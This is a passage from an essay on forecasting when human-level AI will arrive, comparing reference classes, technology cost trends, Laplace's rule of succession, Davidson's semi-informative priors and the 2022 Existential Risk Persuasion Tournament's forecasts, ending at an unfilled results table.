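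Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available in some past year and comparing the result with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, so each doubling of production takes about the same time. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly better. It also found that when one law gave a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation of a forecast.

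Steady exponential improvement is not peculiar to computers. Nagy and colleagues found it in beer production and gas pipelines too, only much slower.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such extrapolations. They took 53 technologies, calculated the average yearly change over five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Doing this from every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts. In their basic model, costs follow a trend but receive a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

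τ + τ²/*m*

In Farmer and Lafond's basic model of technology costs, a forecast's expected squared error is proportional to the number of years ahead plus the square of that number divided by the years of data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from estimating the trend with limited data. Errors are in the logarithm of cost, so they measure proportional differences. With five years of data, the sum is 5 + 25/5 = 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 + 400/5 = 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large at 20 years as at five. Actual squared errors were about double the basic model's because good and bad years tended to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this.

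Farmer and Lafond's results support extending trends, with two caveats. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the data there were thin. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They say that their basic results do not depend much on which technologies they include, but they made this selection using each technology's whole history, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which trends were about to stop.

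Farmer and Lafond saw clear structural breaks in their data, where a trend changed abruptly, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Using more years of past data, at least up to 16, also improved the forecasts, as we would expect if the underlying rate usually stays the same.

For AI, this class suggests extending the measured trends in computation, cost and benchmark scores without any discount for what people promised in the 1960s. The difficulty is finding a suitable unit. Farmer and Lafond used cost because it is comparable across technologies, but they still called the search for units that keep their meaning over time a "ubiquitous problem". A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1990, but nobody has a similar unit of general intelligence. A score of 86% on an exam does not mean that a system is 86% of the way to doing every job.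 A trend can therefore be a good guide to next year's score but of little use for predicting the date of human-level AI.

### Solar power, where the cautious were wrong

Forecasters underestimated solar power for years, and their errors are well documented. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year.

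Official projections of solar capacity were too low. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts, the International Energy Agency's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a figure the world passed in 2016. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate over those seven years was at least 40%. The agency made much the same mistake in later editions of its outlook, projecting that yearly installations would soon level off when in fact they kept rising. Greenpeace's projection of 921 gigawatts by 2030 was also too low, despite the group's obvious interest in solar power. Capacity passed 1,400 gigawatts in 2023.

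An error that repeats in the same direction every year ought to prompt a correction, whatever its cause. The agency fairly replies that its scenarios show what would follow from particular policies, not what it expects to happen, and that governments adopted stronger policies. But many planners used the scenarios as forecasts.

People who extended the price trend did better. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. They noted that electricity from large plants typically costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the world average for large plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents. The projection was somewhat too optimistic, but the actual cost fell within the range.

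Meng and colleagues (2021) made the comparison more systematically by checking past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, some from experts and some from models, against costs in 2019. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the experience curves outperformed the experts in this comparison. But even the models underestimated progress in most of the technologies. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

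Solar sceptics in 2009 had reasonable precedents. Enthusiasts had been promising cheap solar electricity for decades, and it still supplied well under 1% of the world's power. Other energy technologies had disappointed too. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. A forecaster who grouped solar panels with nuclear plants, as energy sources with optimistic promoters, would have expected more disappointment, while one who grouped them with transistors and disk drives, as mass-produced devices with long records of falling prices, would have expected solar prices to keep falling.

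The geothermal paper describes a way to choose between these classes, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Instead of asking experts what a technology will cost, they asked how complex its design is and how much each installation needs customizing. They then used the past rates of cost reduction for technologies of that type. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. The method uses experts to choose the class and statistics to make the forecast, which suits the strengths of each. An engineer could already have said in 2009 that solar panels are simple and standard, while nuclear plants are complicated and often built to order.

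Even after settling on a class of past cases, a forecaster can still choose how to group them. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that cost projections for machines that split water differ materially depending on whether the forecaster pools different designs and regions, even when the assumed rate of learning is the same.

### Past transformations and a superforecaster's two questions

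If human-level AI would change the whole economy, the right comparison may be with other inventions that did so. The economist Robin Hanson uses the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He estimates that the economy grew 60 to 250 times as fast in each new era as in the one before. The world economy now doubles in about 15 years, so a similar jump would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

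The transitions to farming and to industry suggest that the next transformation could be enormous, but they give little help with its date. The estimate depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of the economy. Two transitions in about 10,000 years average one every 5,000 years, which puts the chance of another in the next 30 years at about 0.6%. Hanson instead counts doublings, and the industrial economy has had nearly as many in under three centuries as the farming economy had in its whole history. By that count, another transition within decades would be unsurprising.

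A larger class would include general-purpose technologies, such as lasers, integrated circuits and the internet, which affect many industries. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found that MIT's *Technology Review* had been poor at picking breakthrough technologies. It suggested watching general-purpose technologies instead, because many of them improve rapidly for decades before they become economical in a new use. In practice, watching them means returning to measured trends.

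The choice between comparing capabilities and comparing economic effects matters a great deal, as a forecast by the superforecaster Malcolm Murray shows. In an essay of 31 March 2025, which *Superforecasting the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Murray described looking at historical base rates and weighing them heavily as the most important technique of superforecasters. He then asked two questions about the end of 2030:

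- Will there be an AI that can do every cognitive digital task at least as well as the best human, as fast and as cheaply? Murray gave this 60%.
- Will the United States have had a year in which the economy grew by 19% or more? Murray gave 90% to the answer being no.

Murray wrote that the two questions have separate base rates. In the official American figures, which begin in 1930, the fastest year of growth was 1942, when wartime production raised output by just under 19%. A yes on the economic question would require a new record, so the historical frequency is zero in more than ninety years. The remaining 10% is a large allowance for something that has never happened. For digital tasks there is no comparable count of years, and the relevant history is how quickly AI has been mastering them.

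Murray's first question sets a higher bar than the surveys' definition of human-level machine intelligence because the AI must match the best human, but a lower one because it leaves out physical work. The question will not resolve until the end of 2030, so the 60% forecast is not evidence that such an AI will exist by then. It does show that someone can weigh base rates heavily and still expect AI to do all digital work within six years. People who say that the outside view requires long timelines have already chosen which past cases to compare with.

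*Superforecasting the future of AI* is a blog post by someone who studied in the 1970s how computers might process meaning, and who co-wrote a 1976 article predicting a program that could read and understand a Shakespeare play. About a decade later, that whole approach to AI was collapsing. The post objects that Murray treated the path to general AI as a single kind of process. If the path requires several different breakthroughs, the pace of progress on current methods is a poor guide to when the others will come. More careful use of base rates won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about causes.

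### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky reasoned from how a self-improving AI would work that it might surpass humanity very quickly. Hanson replied that people should rely on general patterns that have held up across many past events. A new theory about a single future event hasn't been tested in this way, however persuasive it sounds, and anyone close enough to a project can think of reasons why it is special, as Kahneman's textbook team presumably could.

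Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view beats detailed planning when the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. A student's next thesis chapter, for example, will probably run late for the same reasons as the last. But he saw no reason to expect it to work when two things merely look alike, because outcomes depend on causes, not resemblance. In a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he complained that people used the phrase to end arguments. One person says that AI is like earlier AI projects, another says that it is like the arrival of human intelligence, and each accuses the other of ignoring the outside view. For truly new events, he recommended reasoning from causes to rough conclusions, without exact dates.

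Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a different complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He argued that the good evidence for the outside view is about using base rates, but people had extended the term to analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and corrections for bias, which then seemed more credible because they shared the name. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

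The research on cost trends does not fully support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Farmer and Lafond applied one simple model to beer, aluminium, transistors and DNA sequencing. The model used no information about why any of them was improving, yet it forecast costs reasonably well. This counts against the demand that past cases have closely similar causes. But Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology's costs from its own trend, and used the pooled cases to estimate how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Very different cases can therefore help estimate the size of errors even when they are useless for predicting the speed of progress.

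Hanson's warning about special reasons remains the best argument for starting from past cases. But the class he uses, growth eras, contains two transitions and implies changes that most people who appeal to the outside view would dismiss as wild. Kokotajlo's proposal is the easiest to adopt. Forecasters would replace "I am taking the outside view" with a claim that others can check, such as "I am comparing this with public predictions of human-level AI before 1980."

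### Three tests for a reference class

No rule picks the correct class, but some classes are plainly worse than others, and a forecaster can test them before using them.

A forecaster should choose past cases whose outcomes had causes that still apply. Different estimates can draw on different evidence. The record of AI researchers' predictions can still show how much enthusiasts exaggerate, but recent measurements are a better guide to the speed of progress, and the 53 technologies are a better guide to the likely size of the forecasting error.

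The class needs enough cases, because a percentage from a small class is very uncertain. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 forecasts covered nine fields, so if computers and communication made up a ninth of it, the 80% success rate for that field comes from about eleven forecasts. If those forecasts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/11), or 12 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. They shared a cause, so the rate is even more uncertain. Two economic transitions are too few to give a rate at all.

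Forecasters should write down which past cases count, and what counts as success, before adding up the results. Nearly everyone who discusses AI forecasts already knows which class of cases favours their view. A sceptic can cite the AI promises of the 1960s, or hydrogen and carbon capture, which have repeatedly fallen short of projections, while an enthusiast can cite solar power. Deciding in advance is difficult with famous examples, whose outcomes everyone knows. It is easier to do as Albright did and score every item on a list compiled for another purpose. A forecaster who has tried several classes should also publish the results from those left out of the forecast.

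## Turning missed predictions into a probability

After choosing which past cases to count, a forecaster still has to turn them into a probability. The missed AI dates can be used to judge how far to believe experts, to count the years in which nobody succeeded, or to measure how late predictions run. Each use gives a different answer, and each assumes that some pattern from the past still holds.

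### When experts say "soon"

Doctors face a similar problem when they interpret a test. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of an 80-year-old man with a positive blood test for prostate cancer. The test is positive in 72% of men who have the cancer and 7% of men who don't, so the likelihood ratio is about 10.3. If the man had an 80% chance of cancer before the test, his odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 10.3 gives about 41 to 1, or a 98% chance of cancer.

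A forecaster can treat an expert's announcement the same way. Suppose the base rate gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. If experts say "soon" 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 10%. If they say it 90% of the time when it is true but 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 14%.

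A long record of false alarms therefore pulls the ratio down towards 1, where the forecast equals the base rate. The record would push the forecast below the base rate only if experts said "soon" more often when the event was far off than when it was near. If the percentages were reversed, with experts saying "soon" 60% of the time when it was true and 90% when it was false, the ratio would be two thirds and the forecast would fall to about 7%.

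That reversal is possible because people who have barely started on a problem may not yet see what makes it hard, as the first AI researchers did not. But researchers also grow more confident when their systems start to work. The history of AI can't show which effect is stronger, because it supplies only one of the two percentages. Missed predictions show how often experts say "soon" when human-level AI is far away, but nobody has yet observed how often they say it in the years just before human-level AI arrives.

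The missing percentage can't exceed 100%, however, which limits how much a prediction should raise a forecast. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and were wrong. If a similar share would say so today even with such machines more than 20 years away, one such answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 100/27, or 3.7, and can raise a 10% forecast to no more than 29%. Multiplying by 3.7 for each of twenty answers isn't justified if the people giving them have the same information.

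Canadian weather warnings show how overusing an alarm makes it less informative. According to Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, forecasters added a reminder that storms can produce tornadoes to 1,660 severe thunderstorm warnings in 2022, or 43% of the total, far more than the number of tornadoes. Readers learn little from the reminder, but it gives them no reason to think a tornado is less likely than in any other severe storm. Forecasters also need to detect tornadoes and warn people early, as well as avoid false alarms. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that American tornado forecasters met their false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed their goals for detection and early warning.

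How quickly a forecaster should stop trusting a source depends on how confident its predictions were. The blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. In one, each new type of American weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and in the other it has no chance. If the theories start out equally credible, three new weapons without a strike lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%. If the chance in the first theory were 90% per weapon, its probability would fall to about 0.1%. Simon and Minsky made confident predictions, so they should lose a lot of credibility for their misses. But as the post points out, when a pundit keeps announcing an old man's imminent death, losing trust in the pundit means going back to the actuarial table, not expecting the man to live longer than it suggests.

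Sceptics sometimes overlook this step. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives as one reason that some well-known people with short timelines have been wrong about AGI before. Their record is a good reason to ignore their dates, but a confident forecast of no AGI by 2030 has to come from other evidence, such as the post's claim that AGI still needs fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

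This method assumes that experts still make forecasts the way they used to. The old false-alarm rate may understate how informative today's forecasts are if researchers now base them on measurements that did not exist in 1960, or overstate it if companies now gain more from announcing progress.

### Counting the years without success

A forecaster can also ignore what experts say and count failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable the next sunrise is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, after *n* trials without a success, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and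 taking the share of successes gives the same answer.

The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Most people date the start of AI research to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. By 2022, researchers had gone 66 years without building human-level AI. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of success within ten more years at 10/(66 + 10 + 1), or about 13%.

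The probability can depend on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a two-thirds chance of having no earthquakes. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's correction makes the chance of the event *t*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the time already observed and *t* is the time ahead, and the result is the same in any unit. For AI in 2022, the choice of unit hardly matters. Counting in years gives 13.0%, counting in months gives 13.1%, and the corrected formula gives 13.2%.

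The starting assumption matters much more. Under Laplace's rule, the scientists at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of building human-level AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule doesn't account for the long time that ambitious research usually takes. It also treats success as certain if people keep trying for long enough. If the first *m* trials turn out alike, the chance that all *n* do is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows (Zabell, 1989). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an alternative from the biologist that leaves some probability for an unbroken run lasting for ever. Someone who thinks human-level AI may be impossible needs a rule of that kind.

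*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) lists 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures and the year each was first proposed. Laplace's rule implied, with 90% confidence, that between 6 and 16 of them would be settled within three years and between 11 and 24 within five. One commenter objected that the conjectures' fates are correlated, so the experiment is closer to a single test than to 206. For example, a new method that proved many theorems at once would make all the forecasts too low.

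### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix Laplace's rule for AI without adding any opinion about how close researchers are. He forecast the arrival of AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Unlike human-level machine intelligence, this definition leaves out physical work. He called his priors "semi-informative" because they use a little outside knowledge about how long such projects take.

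His most important change was to the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. If it is 1/*N* instead, and the forecaster still adds one imaginary success to the record, the chance of success within *m* years after *n* failed ones becomes

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson forecast from the end of 2020 to 2036, so *n* was 64 and *m* was 16. Laplace's rule gives 20% for that period, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4%.

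Davidson chose 1/300 after looking at several reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Because they were all successes, he assumed only a 25% chance of AGI within a century of work, which corresponds to about 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, though he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

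The failures change the formula's result only slightly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1%. Sixty-four years of failure lower it to 4.2%, because someone who expected the work to take centuries would not be surprised that it is unfinished after 64 years. Davidson concluded that past failure alone could not justify a forecast below about 5% for 2036. A lower forecast requires a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be correct, but it needs evidence other than the missed dates.

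The forecaster must also choose when to start counting, which should be a point before which failure is little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The later start raises the forecast for 2036 from 9% to 12% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and from 20% to 43% under Laplace's rule. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the forecast to about 0.2%, but only by treating a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years.

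This method can represent a regime change by moving the start date. Someone who thought that deep learning changed the process in 2010 would count only 12 failures by 2022, and Laplace's rule would then give a 10/23, or 43%, chance of AGI in the next ten years, instead of 13%. For someone who still thinks the new approach will probably need centuries, and so uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same restart raises the forecast only from 2.7% to 3.1%.

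Davidson's third choice was what to count as a trial. Besides calendar years, he used each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers had done and each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single system. The table gives his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
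| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high estimates for computation already give half their weight to a late start. Davidson combined the three units, reserved an initial 10% for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI arriving before 2020. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, puts the central estimate for 2050 at about 11%.

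Davidson found that the forecast rises if AGI requires several separate breakthroughs, provided that the chance of success within the first century stays fixed. Requiring two independent achievements raised his estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it makes early success very unlikely and so moves probability into later decades. The result depends on not knowing how many of the breakthroughs have already happened. A sceptic with good evidence that several are still missing can justifiably give a lower number.

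A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, saying it had no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to assign to it. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of identical lottery draws. He defends the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over very different amounts of effort, and argues that his inputs affect the results far more than the formula does. Still, the inputs are largely judgement. The philosopher John D. Norton argues that we may use precise probabilities only when the background facts are precise enough to support them. Nothing known about AGI in 2021 could distinguish 7% from 9%, and Davidson thought that only the first digit meant anything. He also suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, which would be better evidence than any argument about the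 formula.

### When the inputs grow faster

Counting calendar years assumes that each year of research is about as likely to produce AGI as any other. Counting researchers or computation instead assumes that each 1% increase has the same chance of success. Davidson used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 should be about as likely to succeed as going from a million to two million.

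The number of researchers in the United States, adjusted for their effectiveness, grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson assumed that a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year suits a field growing at that rate. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year contained about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 past years then count as about 159 of those years, and the 16 future years as about 40. The forecast becomes 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, double the estimate from calendar years.

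Faster growth adds failed trials to the past as well as new trials to the future. Under Laplace's rule these effects almost cancel, so steady growth of 11% gives nearly the same forecast as steady growth of 4%. An acceleration has a much larger effect. Suppose each of the ten years after 2022 brings four times as much growth as an average year since 1956 (an invented figure). There are then 40 future trials against 66 failures, and the forecast rises from 13% to 40/107, or 37%. A slowdown lowers the forecast, and Davidson's estimate for 2100 is modest partly because he assumed slower growth after 2036.

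To count trials by computation, Davidson had to guess how much developers would spend. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million, and he considered figures between $100 million and $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036. If each 1% increase in computation is a trial, a doubling contains about 70 trials, and a year of fourfold growth contains roughly 140. If growth in computation has sped up, a sceptic who still counts calendar years is assuming, without checking, that the process hasn't changed. But if AGI depends on ideas that more computation can't provide, counting computation exaggerates how much developers are really trying.

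*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who takes 100 milligrams of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice, then 250, then 500, and is fine each time. He laughs at the doctor's warnings and dies after taking 1,000. The earlier doses were evidence that small amounts were safe, but much weaker evidence about a larger one. The failure of AI programs on the computers of 1970 is likewise weak evidence about programs trained with billions of times as much computation. It would be stronger evidence if something other than computation had held those programs back.

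None of these versions counts partial success. If AGI does not arrive, a year counts as a failure even if AI systems learned to write software that year. Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. The fall would be the same however much AI improved in the meantime. He acknowledged that his method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are advancing, which some people consider the most important evidence.

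### Multiplying by a lateness factor

Experts' dates may still be useful even if they are consistently too early, because a forecaster can multiply the predicted waits by a lateness factor. This factor is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait in past predictions. It was about 1.6 for the students in Buehler's thesis study and 4 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction. If experts give a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, a factor of 2 changes these to 10 and 40 years.

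A single factor hides how much predictions vary, so it is better to use the whole spread of past factors, as planners do with road costs. In a hypothetical set of ten past predictions, nine events took 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 times as long as predicted, and one never happened. If experts now predict an event in 20 years, it will happen within 10 years only if the factor is 0.5 or less. That was true in one of the ten cases, so the forecast probability is 10%. It will happen within 40 years only if the factor is 2 or less, which was true in six of the ten cases, so the probability is 60%.

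Predictions of human-level AI don't yet have a final ratio of actual to predicted wait, because the machines don't exist. In 1960, Simon expected them within 20 years. By 2022 the wait had reached 62 years, so his ratio was at least 3.1. Minsky's 1967 forecast of roughly 30 years had a ratio of at least 1.8. These minimums grow every year. Leaving out the unfinished cases would understate how overoptimistic experts have been. Using completed predictions about chess or software instead requires assuming that people misjudge the wait for general intelligence by a similar proportion.

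The method also assumes that forecasters are as overoptimistic as they used to be. It still works when the pace of progress changes and experts notice, which makes it more robust than a count of failed years, but it can go wrong when the experts themselves change. Researchers who grew up with stories of AI winters may already have added years to their answers to avoid looking foolish, in which case a forecaster who doubles those answers corrects for the same history twice. A 2016 survey of AI researchers allows a direct test of such corrections, because many of the predicted dates have now passed.

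Forecasters can easily make a similar mistake when combining methods. Suppose a forecaster gets 13% from Laplace's rule and then halves it because AI experts have always been wrong. The 13% already reflects 66 years without success. The experts' false alarms are a reason not to raise the estimate much when they say "soon", but to justify halving it, the forecaster would need evidence that experts say "soon" more often when human-level AI is far away than when it is near.

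## How forecasters who expected delay did in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked forecasters about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Some participants distrusted predictions about AI because earlier ones had failed, and they debated others who gave more weight to recent progress. The organisers also asked about technical progress, including how well AI systems would do on particular tests. Some of those answers are now known, and the first results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

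### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that name by forecasting well on topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others studied nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. On questions about AI, "domain experts" means the AI specialists.

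Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
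3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions together.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

The organisers also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90% to sound bolder raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

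For long-run questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this idea on short-run questions in *Reciprocal Scoring*. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy about the real outcome, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. But the method rewards agreement, so if everyone expects superforecasters to discount AI predictions heavily, the winning answer includes that discount whether or not it is justified. On the questions about existential risk, participants also gave their own beliefs without a reward, and the organisers mostly reported those.

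Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied, and Karger calls those selected a convenience sample. He says the experts may have been younger than usual and more often connected to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

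### Missed predictions as a reason for later dates

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes many of the summaries that each team wrote of its members' arguments. At least five of the nine teams quoted mentioned earlier predictions that had been too optimistic. One wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that readers should be sceptical of their forecasts. Another noted that AI had missed its forecast dates before.

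The evidence behind these remarks was sometimes thin. One team supported its claim with two Wikipedia articles, one of them a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, though it added that forecasts are not always too optimistic. Another team cited Kurzweil as someone whose bold claims about imminent AGI had not come true, but his best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, was still seven years away in 2022.

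The teams also drew different conclusions from the record. One proposed giving less weight to people who expected AGI soon, which is reasonable when a source has raised many false alarms. Another wrote that "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic" and used this to support forecasts near 0% for AGI by 2030 and between 15% and 40% by 2050. This is a stronger inference, and false alarms alone cannot justify a particular low number. In the passages Hadshar quotes, no team says how much to discount optimistic predictions.

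Other participants responded by citing surprising recent progress. One team pointed out that AI research had lately been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Another mentioned Gato, a single DeepMind model that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. The same team added that on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the expected date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. In its summary, one team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

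The team that mentioned Gato described its main disagreement. Members with short timelines were extending the trends of the past year or two, while those with long timelines remembered that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions about it had overlooked the difficulties.

Forecasters who expected delay had several reasons besides the record of overoptimistic predictions. Some thought AGI would need new breakthroughs, because earlier methods had also improved quickly before reaching their limits. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and one team argued that nobody can tell from the early part of the curve when growth will slow. Others expected regulation or war to slow research.

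Debate in the merged teams produced little convergence overall. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. On other questions, people changed their forecasts after opponents pointed out facts they had missed. The organisers had too few early forecasts on the short-run questions to measure changes, so they could not tell whether debate had improved the predictions about AI tests.

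### The dates they gave

The main timing question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. This is an easier target than human-level machine intelligence, which includes every task.

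The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, which means the typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance of success before 2035. The median AI expert expected it in 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered, but only nine AI experts did, so one or two more answers could have moved the experts' median by years. A broader group of 23 or 24 experts from all fields also had a median of 2046, but it included those nine.

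Superforecasters gave later dates on other questions too. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while domain experts expected this by 2038. Superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the five AI specialists who answered gave 9% and 46%.

These long-run forecasts are rough. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, some of them must have contradicted themselves. They also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the chance they gave of Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour,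 or an equally deep transformation, which may explain part of that gap.

### Results on the AI tests

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about well-known tests of AI, and participants had considered the actual result unlikely on each one.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters' probability of the result | Domain experts' probability |
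|---|---|---|---|
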